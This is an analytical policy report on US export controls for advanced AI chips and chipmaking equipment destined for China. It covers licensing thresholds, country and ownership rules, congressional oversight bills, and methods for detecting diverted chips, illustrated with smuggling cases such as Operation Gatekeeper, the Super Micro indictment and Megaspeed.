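| An approved packaging company gives the confirmation | Available for other designers | Closed in the same cases |

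이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported for a South Korean trade newspaper that the change was aimed at Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia, which could split a design to stay below the transistor limit and order the parts from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. The same exception had mainly served small designers without approved status. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, so legitimate business in South Korea may also suffer.

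The rule also requires manufacturers to get a licence to ship a chip in the controlled category to any country if its designer is neither approved nor authorised (National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

Authorised status is temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval by more than eight months, to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant can remain authorised for only 180 days. Unless BIS extends the deadline again, designers that rely on this status will need individual approval by about the end of June 2027, and any backlog at BIS could delay ordinary products.

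Under the present rule, TSMC could have stopped Sophgo's order without recognising the design as Huawei's, because Sophgo is Chinese and TSMC would have needed either a licence or BIS approval of Sophgo as a designer. A front company in Taiwan or Japan with a concealed Chinese parent would be harder to catch, because the foundry would first have to discover who owned it.

### Penalties for supplying SMIC

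SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, but several foreign suppliers continued to sell to it. Kharon (2026), which researches sanctions and export-control risks, describes penalties that BIS imposed in 2026. In February, the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million, the second-largest penalty in BIS's history.

Applied had learned from a letter in September 2020 that certain sales to SMIC now needed a licence. It feared that waiting for one could put $1 billion of business a year at risk. Its ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied began assembling these machines partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea, wrongly believing that enough work abroad would make them foreign products outside US export rules. Customs law has such a test for tariffs, but export-control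 law does not.

The smaller cases involved more basic mistakes. The German company Exyte was fined $1.5 million in January because its Chinese subsidiary did not realise US rules could apply to goods passing from a distributor in China to a customer in China. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian maker of brushes used in chipmaking, settled in April for a little over $1.5 million. It had no formal export-compliance procedures and did not know that even these unspecialised goods needed a licence if SMIC was the buyer.

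These cases show that BIS can punish suppliers that do business in the United States or allied countries. However, Applied's settlement came more than five years after the warning letter, and the committee considers the penalties too small to deter violations. Future cases may also be harder to investigate, because Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions and some distributors may stop naming their customers.

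### Servicing, spare parts and the MATCH Act

A chipmaking machine needs parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as it runs, so a supplier can keep a restricted factory working without selling it a new machine. The committee cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML DUV scanners with second-hand components and outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production.

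US officials are unlikely to see such work. They need Chinese permission to visit a factory, which can take weeks or months to get, and Chinese security personnel escort them during the inspection. A company can also equip a new factory before any restrictions apply to it. Huali Microelectronics was not on the Entity List while it was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would replace many restrictions on particular factories with restrictions on the whole of China. It covers "chokepoint" tools, which China cannot readily make for itself. US officials would first negotiate with allied governments for matching controls. If gaps remained, the administration would have to impose its own controls on foreign companies, for example by requiring a US licence for a Dutch scanner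 built with American technology or containing more than a set share of American parts.

An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that lawmakers had softened this to require US permission instead. The effect would depend on how often officials granted permission. ASML had told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, so it could lose a good deal of revenue under a strict policy.

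### Could the controls speed up independent supply?

Opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls give China and US allies a reason to build supply chains without American companies. According to CSIS, Beijing has used earlier controls to justify large investments in the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly from concern about US control through their software. CSIS was writing about tracking devices in chips, but a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker would have a similar incentive, because it could avoid some US controls by replacing American parts.

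The committee replies that China was already seeking independence, as its 2015 industrial plan and 2017 AI strategy show. Controls may still have made the effort more urgent, and the earlier plans don't show how much controls contributed to China's growth in chipmaking. The case for controls is strongest for EUV scanners, where China has gone years without a replacement that works at scale. It is weaker for etching, deposition and cleaning tools, which Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already make. A ban on those tools would guarantee the companies customers and let them improve their machines in working factories.

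The buying spree of 2022 to 2024 suggests that partial controls can give Chinese factories both a reason and an opportunity to stockpile. A long negotiation with allies under the MATCH Act could have the same effect unless governments restricted sales during the talks.

### Chinese chips as a second source

A country that cannot get American chips, or does not want to depend on them, could turn to Huawei, but it would now have to compete with Chinese buyers for a small supply. It would also have to adapt its software, since most AI developers use Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, and about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer incompatible alternatives.

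BIS's May 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese-designed chips adds a legal risk for users, even outside China and the United States. US rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service a controlled item knowing that it was involved in a violation. BIS reasons that these chips probably depend on American technology or equipment and may have been made or supplied without a required licence.

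A Malaysian data centre that bought Ascend 910B processors might own some of the dies diverted in the TSMC case. Asking the supplier for proof of authorisation, as BIS advised, would help only if the supplier told the truth. A cloud company that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to heed the warning, but a state-owned buyer already cut off from American suppliers has much less to lose by ignoring it.

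## Deciding which chips may be sold to whom

Chinese developers still want American AI chips because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of their own. A rule for those sales needs a performance threshold to define which chips it covers, a list of destinations and owners to define which buyers it covers, and a standard for reviewing sales of covered chips to those buyers. Officials may refuse almost every sale, judge applications case by case, allow sales up to a quota, or require no licence. The US government has changed the threshold, the list and the review standard several times since 2022.

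### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits, the bit length doubles but the chip does about half as many operations a second, so its TPP is almost the same. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,832 gives its computing power in H100-equivalents.

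TPP measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. It leaves out how fast the chip can read its own memory and exchange data with other chips, and both affect what a buyer can do with the chip.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which still had a TPP of 15,832. Slow links can slow training, because chips that share a model have to keep passing results to each other, but engineers can schedule much of that traffic while the chips are calculating. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

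In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To catch weaker chips that a buyer could combine, BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

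Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below both limits. Its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, and its density is 2.9 on a die of 814 square millimetres.

An H20 has only 15% of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it can run a model faster for a single user because it has faster memory. To produce each token for that user, a chip has to read all of the model's weights. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H20's memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes a second allows about 57 tokens a second, while the H100's 3,350 allows about 48. The H100 is far ahead when serving many users at once, because it can then do many calculations each time it reads the weights. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 because of its memory and link speeds. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

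| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3,350 | Covered since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3,350 | Outside the 2022 rule, covered since 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 | Outside the 2023 rule, licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review for China since January 2026 |
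| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 1.32 | 6,000 | The same |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial for China |

A threshold for each chip also doesn't limit how many chips a company can buy. A million H20s would have the same raw computing power as 150,000 H100s, though they would need more buildings and electricity. To limit the total, a government would have to set a quota or review each order.

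### Destinations and owners

If a rule listed only countries, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The 2023 rule therefore also covered overseas companies with headquarters in China, and it added countries in the Middle East, as Reuters reported. Like foundries, exporters then have trouble finding a hidden owner.

FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that favours tight controls on China, argued that sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Southeast Asia remained a gap in those controls. It could not tell how many chips had been sold this way, but orders from the region had surged. Commerce Department guidance allowed firms that had bought controlled chips without a licence to keep running them until further notice. It also did not require chip producers to check whether their orders were going to such subsidiaries.

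Ownership tests also miss buyers that have no Chinese owner but resell their chips or rent them to Chinese customers. Until November 2026, a Singaporean company of this kind could buy advanced chips without a licence.

### Tiers for the whole world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an attempt to deal with such intermediaries by requiring a licence worldwide and then exempting or limiting countries according to how far the US government trusted them. It had three tiers:

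- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including Singapore, India, Israel and Poland, would each get an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau would face a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

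Each middle-tier country was allocated about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years (790 million / 15,832), enough for one frontier training run at a time. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company a year did not count towards the allocation. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorisation to build elsewhere if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

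A national quota limits the damage from buyers who deceive the exporter. If a country's quota is 50,000 chips, no more than 50,000 can end up in Chinese hands. But it also restricts honest buyers in countries with no record of diversion. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which set such quotas, it objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

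The announcement came days before the rule was due to take effect, so nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. The Trump administration did not issue a replacement for 18 months. Meanwhile, according to Reuters, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

### The licence for five countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 is much narrower. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (rule text quoted in The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*).

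According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the main exemption lets companies export chips without a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Amazon could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption saves BIS from reviewing the largest and best-known buyers and also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in all five countries.

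The obvious way to evade a list of five countries is to route chips through a country that isn't on it. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but some chips will probably have been diverted by then. The one provision of the rule that applies everywhere requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

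For countries outside the five, the rule mostly restores the policy from before the Diffusion Rule. Exporters need a licence for countries that raise national-security or missile concerns, except certain allies. BIS presumes it will approve those applications unless the country is also under an arms embargo. The same presumption applies to the United Arab Emirates where a separate July 2026 rule still requires a licence. The November rule also ended the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights.

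| Design | Buyers it covers | Review standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 rules | China and other listed countries; from 2023, Chinese-owned companies abroad | Mostly presumption of denial | Redesigned chips and foreign intermediaries |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Nearly the whole world | Free sale, quota or denial, by tier | Restricts many honest buyers |
| January 2026 H200 rule | Buyers in China and Macau | Case by case, with a quota | Relies on promises by sellers and buyers |
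| November 2026 rule | Adds five countries and certain data centres anywhere | Licence, with a US-headquarters exemption for the five countries | Buyers can move to an unlisted country |

### What an H200 licence requires

When President Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, he limited them to approved customers and required 25% of the revenue to go to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X comes just under both limits. Nvidia had designed chips to fit earlier limits, but Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes this rule as apparently tailored to two existing chips, the MI325X and the H200.

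To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to satisfy several conditions:

1. The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
2. Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
3. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
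4. The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
5. An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's performance.

The third condition is a quota that rises with American sales. If US customers have bought 1.5 million H200s, Nvidia can ship up to 750,000 to China. A new chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero because it would have no American sales. IFP, another Washington research institute, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips in total.

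BIS can check some of the conditions more easily than others. A laboratory can measure TPP, and Nvidia's shipping records should show its American sales. It is much harder to establish what a foundry would have made if it had not been making H200s for China. BIS also has few ways to check how a data centre in China screens its users.

The testing condition may also be meant to let the government collect a tariff. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States to be tested in a laboratory there, and the government can charge the tariff when they arrive. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a 25% tariff announced at the same time was a way to collect the government's share, because the law forbids it to charge a fee for an export licence.

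The January policy was more lenient towards Chinese companies at home than abroad. An application from Alibaba for H200s would get a case-by-case review if the chips were for a data centre in Hangzhou, but would face a presumption of denial if they were for its data centre in Malaysia. A&O Shearman describes the policy under the November rule as covering Chinese-headquartered entities too, so this difference may have disappeared.

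### How many chips were approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 (26%), according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The approved chips would total about 880,000 H100-equivalents if all were H200s, and about 1.16 million if all were MI325Xs. The licences covered large numbers of both, so one million is a reasonable estimate. Chinese companies owned about that much AI computing power at the end of 2025, so full delivery would have roughly doubled it. The financial analyst Stacy Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which is a fair description of their effect on Nvidia's revenue but misleading about their effect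 on China.

Tencent had approval to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000. Together they account for 31% of the approvals. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after getting their licences. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Vishal Mathur, 2026) lists other buyers, including the ride-hailing company Didi, which had approval for 75,000 AMD chips. The figure of 75,000 chips for one buyer from one supplier recurs so often that BIS was probably applying a ceiling, although the published rule does not contain one. A licence for 75,000 H200s would cover two frontier training runs at once.

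Critics see signs of a careless review. The committee found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smugglers. He did not make clear whether BIS had approved those sales. BIS replied that several agencies take part in each decision, and Rasgon pointed out that officials had not approved about three in four of the chips requested. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because companies that expect a limit have a reason to ask for more than they need.

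### How many chips were delivered

Far fewer chips reached China than the licences allowed. By May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were minimal.

Deliveries then increased, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together. The true number could be well above or below this, because the price is a guess and the estimate excludes AMD's deliveries.

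In November Nvidia stopped shipping its Hopper AI chips to China, despite US approval. Barkha Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, announced the halt without giving a reason. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

The Chinese government may have limited sales more than BIS did. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the low sales to Beijing's failure to authorise imports. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 in 2025 and discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing wants its developers to have good chips, but it also wants Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to have customers. If it authorised imports, unused licences could quickly lead to deliveries, provided that they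 were still valid and Nvidia was willing to resume sales. Deliveries are therefore a better guide than approvals to how much computing power China gained, though approvals better reflect what US policy would have allowed.

### Congressional review under the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has no vote on individual chip licences. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give it one, modelled on its reviews of arms sales. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the chipmaker would still apply to the Commerce Department. The department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence in that time by enacting a joint resolution.

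A joint resolution needs the president's signature or, if he vetoes it, a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The president would normally support a licence that his Commerce Department wanted to grant, so opponents would need up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The review would probably stop few licences by itself. It would mainly let lawmakers learn about sales before they happened instead of months afterwards, which might deter officials from approving the most doubtful ones.

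Accounts differ on which chips the bill would cover. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes a draft that covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, the bill would let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and the similar MI308 without a licence to buyers not on a US blacklist. Both versions would cover the H200.

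The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from within the White House (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The bill then waited most of the year for a vote by the full House.

### The state of the defence bill

The bill's best chance is now to be added to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips. The last lawmaker whose consent they needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and Eastland reported that he had given it.

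She described the AI OVERWATCH Act at that point as barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, so this would turn current policy into law while allowing H200 licences to continue. The people she spoke to said the three bills had changed little, but congressional leaders had not released the text, and it was unclear whether it still included the 30-day review.

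Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. The White House often asks for changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Trump has repeatedly said he wants to keep Blackwell chips from China, so he has less reason to object to an 18-month bar than to a congressional check on his licences.

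## Tracing chips after sale and finding diverted ones

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but once the buyer has the chip, they can move it to another building, resell it or ship it to Shanghai without telling anyone. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks that BIS, an exporter or an independent auditor could have in place within about a year, and rate how reliably each would detect a violation. "High" means that even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find the check difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" that a buyer with moderate resources could evade it alone. The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, which they did not test against real smugglers.

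| Check | Stage | Rating | Intrusion on the buyer | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership screening | Before sale | Medium | Slight | Exporters do a simpler version |
| Comparing the order with the buyer's business | Before sale | Low | Slight | Similar checks exist |
| Document tracing | After shipment | Low | Slight | Similar checks exist |
| On-site inspection | After installation | High | Heavy | BIS does some |
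| Video inspection | After installation | Medium | Moderate | Nuclear inspectors use cameras |
| Random return request | After installation | High | Moderate | None |

### Checking the buyer before the sale

Exporters already ask a new customer for its name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose also asking for the full ownership structure, the names of directors and large shareholders, the intended use and the address where the chips will run. The exporter then compares the names with the Entity List and four other US lists of restricted parties. Commercial platforms can do much of this automatically from company filings.

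Ownership screening catches a buyer whose link to a restricted company appears in a public register. It misses owners who hide behind a stand-in and companies too new to be in the screening platform's data, and it cannot detect anything that happens after delivery. The cost is mainly staff time and a subscription, which is small compared with an order worth millions of dollars.

A bigger problem may be a seller who avoids learning how customers will use its chips. BIS calls this self-blinding, and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans for the product. Independent audits of the exporter's screening could expose the practice, but only if the exporter reported its large customers to the auditor. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS check the screening reports against licences and shipping records to find any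 large buyer without a report.

The exporter can also check whether the buyer needs the chips and has enough electricity to run them. It should question a small biology laboratory that orders thousands, for example. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, an order of 10,000 needs 15 megawatts. A site with a 5-megawatt connection could run only about 3,300 of them, so the exporter should find out where the rest are going.

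This comparison costs little, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company with a plausible business. For example, an order of 10,000 chips looks normal for a cloud provider. The electricity supply is harder to fake than a business description because the utility or the landlord can confirm it. However, a buyer could use one real data centre to justify orders from several suppliers.

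### Following the documents

An auditor tracing a sample of chips after shipment first compares the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement to see whether they list the same parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then checks these documents against the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the carrier's record of what it took on board and for whom) and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Software could do much of the reading.

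The method catches careless sellers and shipments that went somewhere other than their declared destination. It gets a low rating because the people under suspicion write many of the documents, and because the records usually stop at the first resale.

Serial numbers are more useful once somebody has found a diverted chip. In November 2026 a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a sample unit it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the required export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. Tracing identified a customer to question, but only after the rack had reached China. Gigabyte has asked the customer to explain and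 says it will stop supplying that customer if it confirms a breach.

Records inside China can also reveal diverted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that Bloomberg found invoices at China's tax authority. According to the invoices, Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. Bloomberg could not determine where Sharetronic got them.

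### Who is liable after a resale

Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with their products unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. A seller that sees suspicious signs must ask questions, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring them. But if it asks reasonable questions and gets convincing lies, it has probably done what the law requires.

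The foreign reseller is liable too, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and an extradition to put anyone on trial. Investigators also need the reseller's records, and may need help from its government to get them.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises resellers to expect more demands for documents, because BIS can ask a chip designer for records of its indirect as well as its direct sales. Making designers liable for every resale would give them a stronger reason to investigate their customers' customers, but also a reason to stop selling to small, honest buyers in places that look risky. Something similar may already be happening, since Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia,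 Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the licensing rule of 19 November 2026.

Local law may not cover the resale. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) describes charges against people connected with Aperia, a Singaporean group. Prosecutors allege that three executives assured Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that went to other buyers. A fifth person faces 41 charges over the purchase of 917 of the servers. He allegedly consented to money laundering by two companies where he was an officer, as CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) also reports. A defence lawyer has called the fraud charges mistaken. The servers went to Malaysia, and in March 2025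 Singapore's home affairs minister said it was not certain whether they had stayed there.

Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to re-export high-performance American chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. However, The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop re-exports.

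### Inspecting a data centre

Before an on-site inspection, the data centre's owner sends the inspectors its licence, a list of chip serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. At the site, the inspectors choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the list.

Inspectors can detect a large theft by checking a modest sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a sample of *n* has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of including at least one of them, which is 96% for a sample of 30. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the same sample has a 26% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to raise the chance to 95%.

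These odds assume that the list is complete and the chips are real. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many should be at a given address. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs; only data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep these logs and report twice a year. Inspectors also need to check that equipment works and that nobody has tampered with its labels. A chip's built-in cryptographic key can confirm its identity if the chip is running, but this check takes more time.

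Inspections cost more than other checks because trained people have to travel to the site and often need the host government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where a cheaper check has found something odd.

Inspectors can travel less if they use video. They can install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to watch nuclear material, or ask the data centre's staff to walk through the building with a camera. The main weakness is that AI can now generate convincing live video of a room that does not exist. Inspectors can make this harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Each fixed camera can also sign its footage with its own key and be placed in view of another camera. Even so, Avellar and Grunewald rate video as only medium.

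The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. Chip inspections could fail in the same way, because an inspector can confirm that every chip on a list is present without learning that the list leaves out a warehouse.

### Asking for chips back

BIS could also check chips without visiting their owners, by requesting that chips be sent in. It would pick serial numbers at random from a central register of chips and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. If a chip didn't arrive, that would lead to an investigation.

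Data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacement each year, which would be nine in a fleet of 2,000. Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add only a small fraction to this work. That is true of one or two requests a year, but a sample of 30 chips from a 2,000-chip site would be more than three times the number it usually replaces in a year. BIS could lend the owner spare chips in the meantime.

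The US government would have to create the register and give its embassies secure storage and staff who can recognise a copy or a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Their high rating seems generous for the longer deadline. A flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours, so an organised smuggler might get one chip back in 48 hours. Getting 20 chips back at once, through customs and without leaving a trace, would be much harder. They also give a high rating to timing a chip's replies to distant servers, which avoids moving the chip but works only once it is installed and connected.

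### Operation Gatekeeper

The US case known as Operation Gatekeeper shows how a buyer can get past a seller's checks. The Wire China, citing a plea agreement, reports that a buyer named Hsu, through his company Hao Global, initially agreed to buy over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo says this was a standard sale to a customer in the United States who "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

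A domestic sale needs no export licence, so BIS had no application to review, and the only check was Lenovo's screening of its customer. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports prosecutors' claim that the smugglers then replaced the chips' labels with those of an invented company and described the goods in shipping papers as generic computer parts. A customs officer who read only the papers would have had no reason to stop the shipment.

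The money was easier to trace. Prosecutors say that Hsu, his company and others received $50 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme. A seller that asked its new customer where the money came from might have become suspicious. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips, about a quarter of the initial order, as having reached China. Authorities seized chips and cash worth more than $50 million.

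### The Super Micro indictment

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025. It does not charge Super Micro.

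The intermediary allegedly could not have stored or used as many chips as it ordered. Comparing the orders with its floor space and electricity would have revealed this, but prosecutors say that insiders at the seller were directing the orders. A company's own compliance check does little if senior staff want the sale to go through, which is a reason to use an outside auditor.

Inspectors visited the facility, and according to the indictment, the conspirators prepared for them by setting up non-working replica servers in the manufacturer's packaging, with labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An inspector who checked the stickers against the list of serial numbers would have wrongly concluded that every server was there.

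Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance, and to test that the equipment works. If the allegations are true, the highest-rated check already in use failed because nobody took these fairly simple steps.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Malaysia. Its customers include Alibaba. Renting to Chinese companies is a separate issue from smuggling, and investigators mainly want to know whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were.

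Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, with hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. This doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could be in a warehouse or at a site nobody has visited.

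In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing Megaspeed hardware there, but did not say how many chips it had found. It also said that its review had found no evidence of diversion. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays later Bloomberg findings that make Nvidia's account harder to rely on. Nvidia had told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Its count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low, and it is unclear whether these overlap with the 50,000 missing from the inventory.

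This inspection was weak because the seller was checking its own customer, using its own list. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips really were missing, ten serial numbers chosen at random from a complete register would have had a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip.

A cruder method, comparing chip imports with data centre capacity, worked better. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts.

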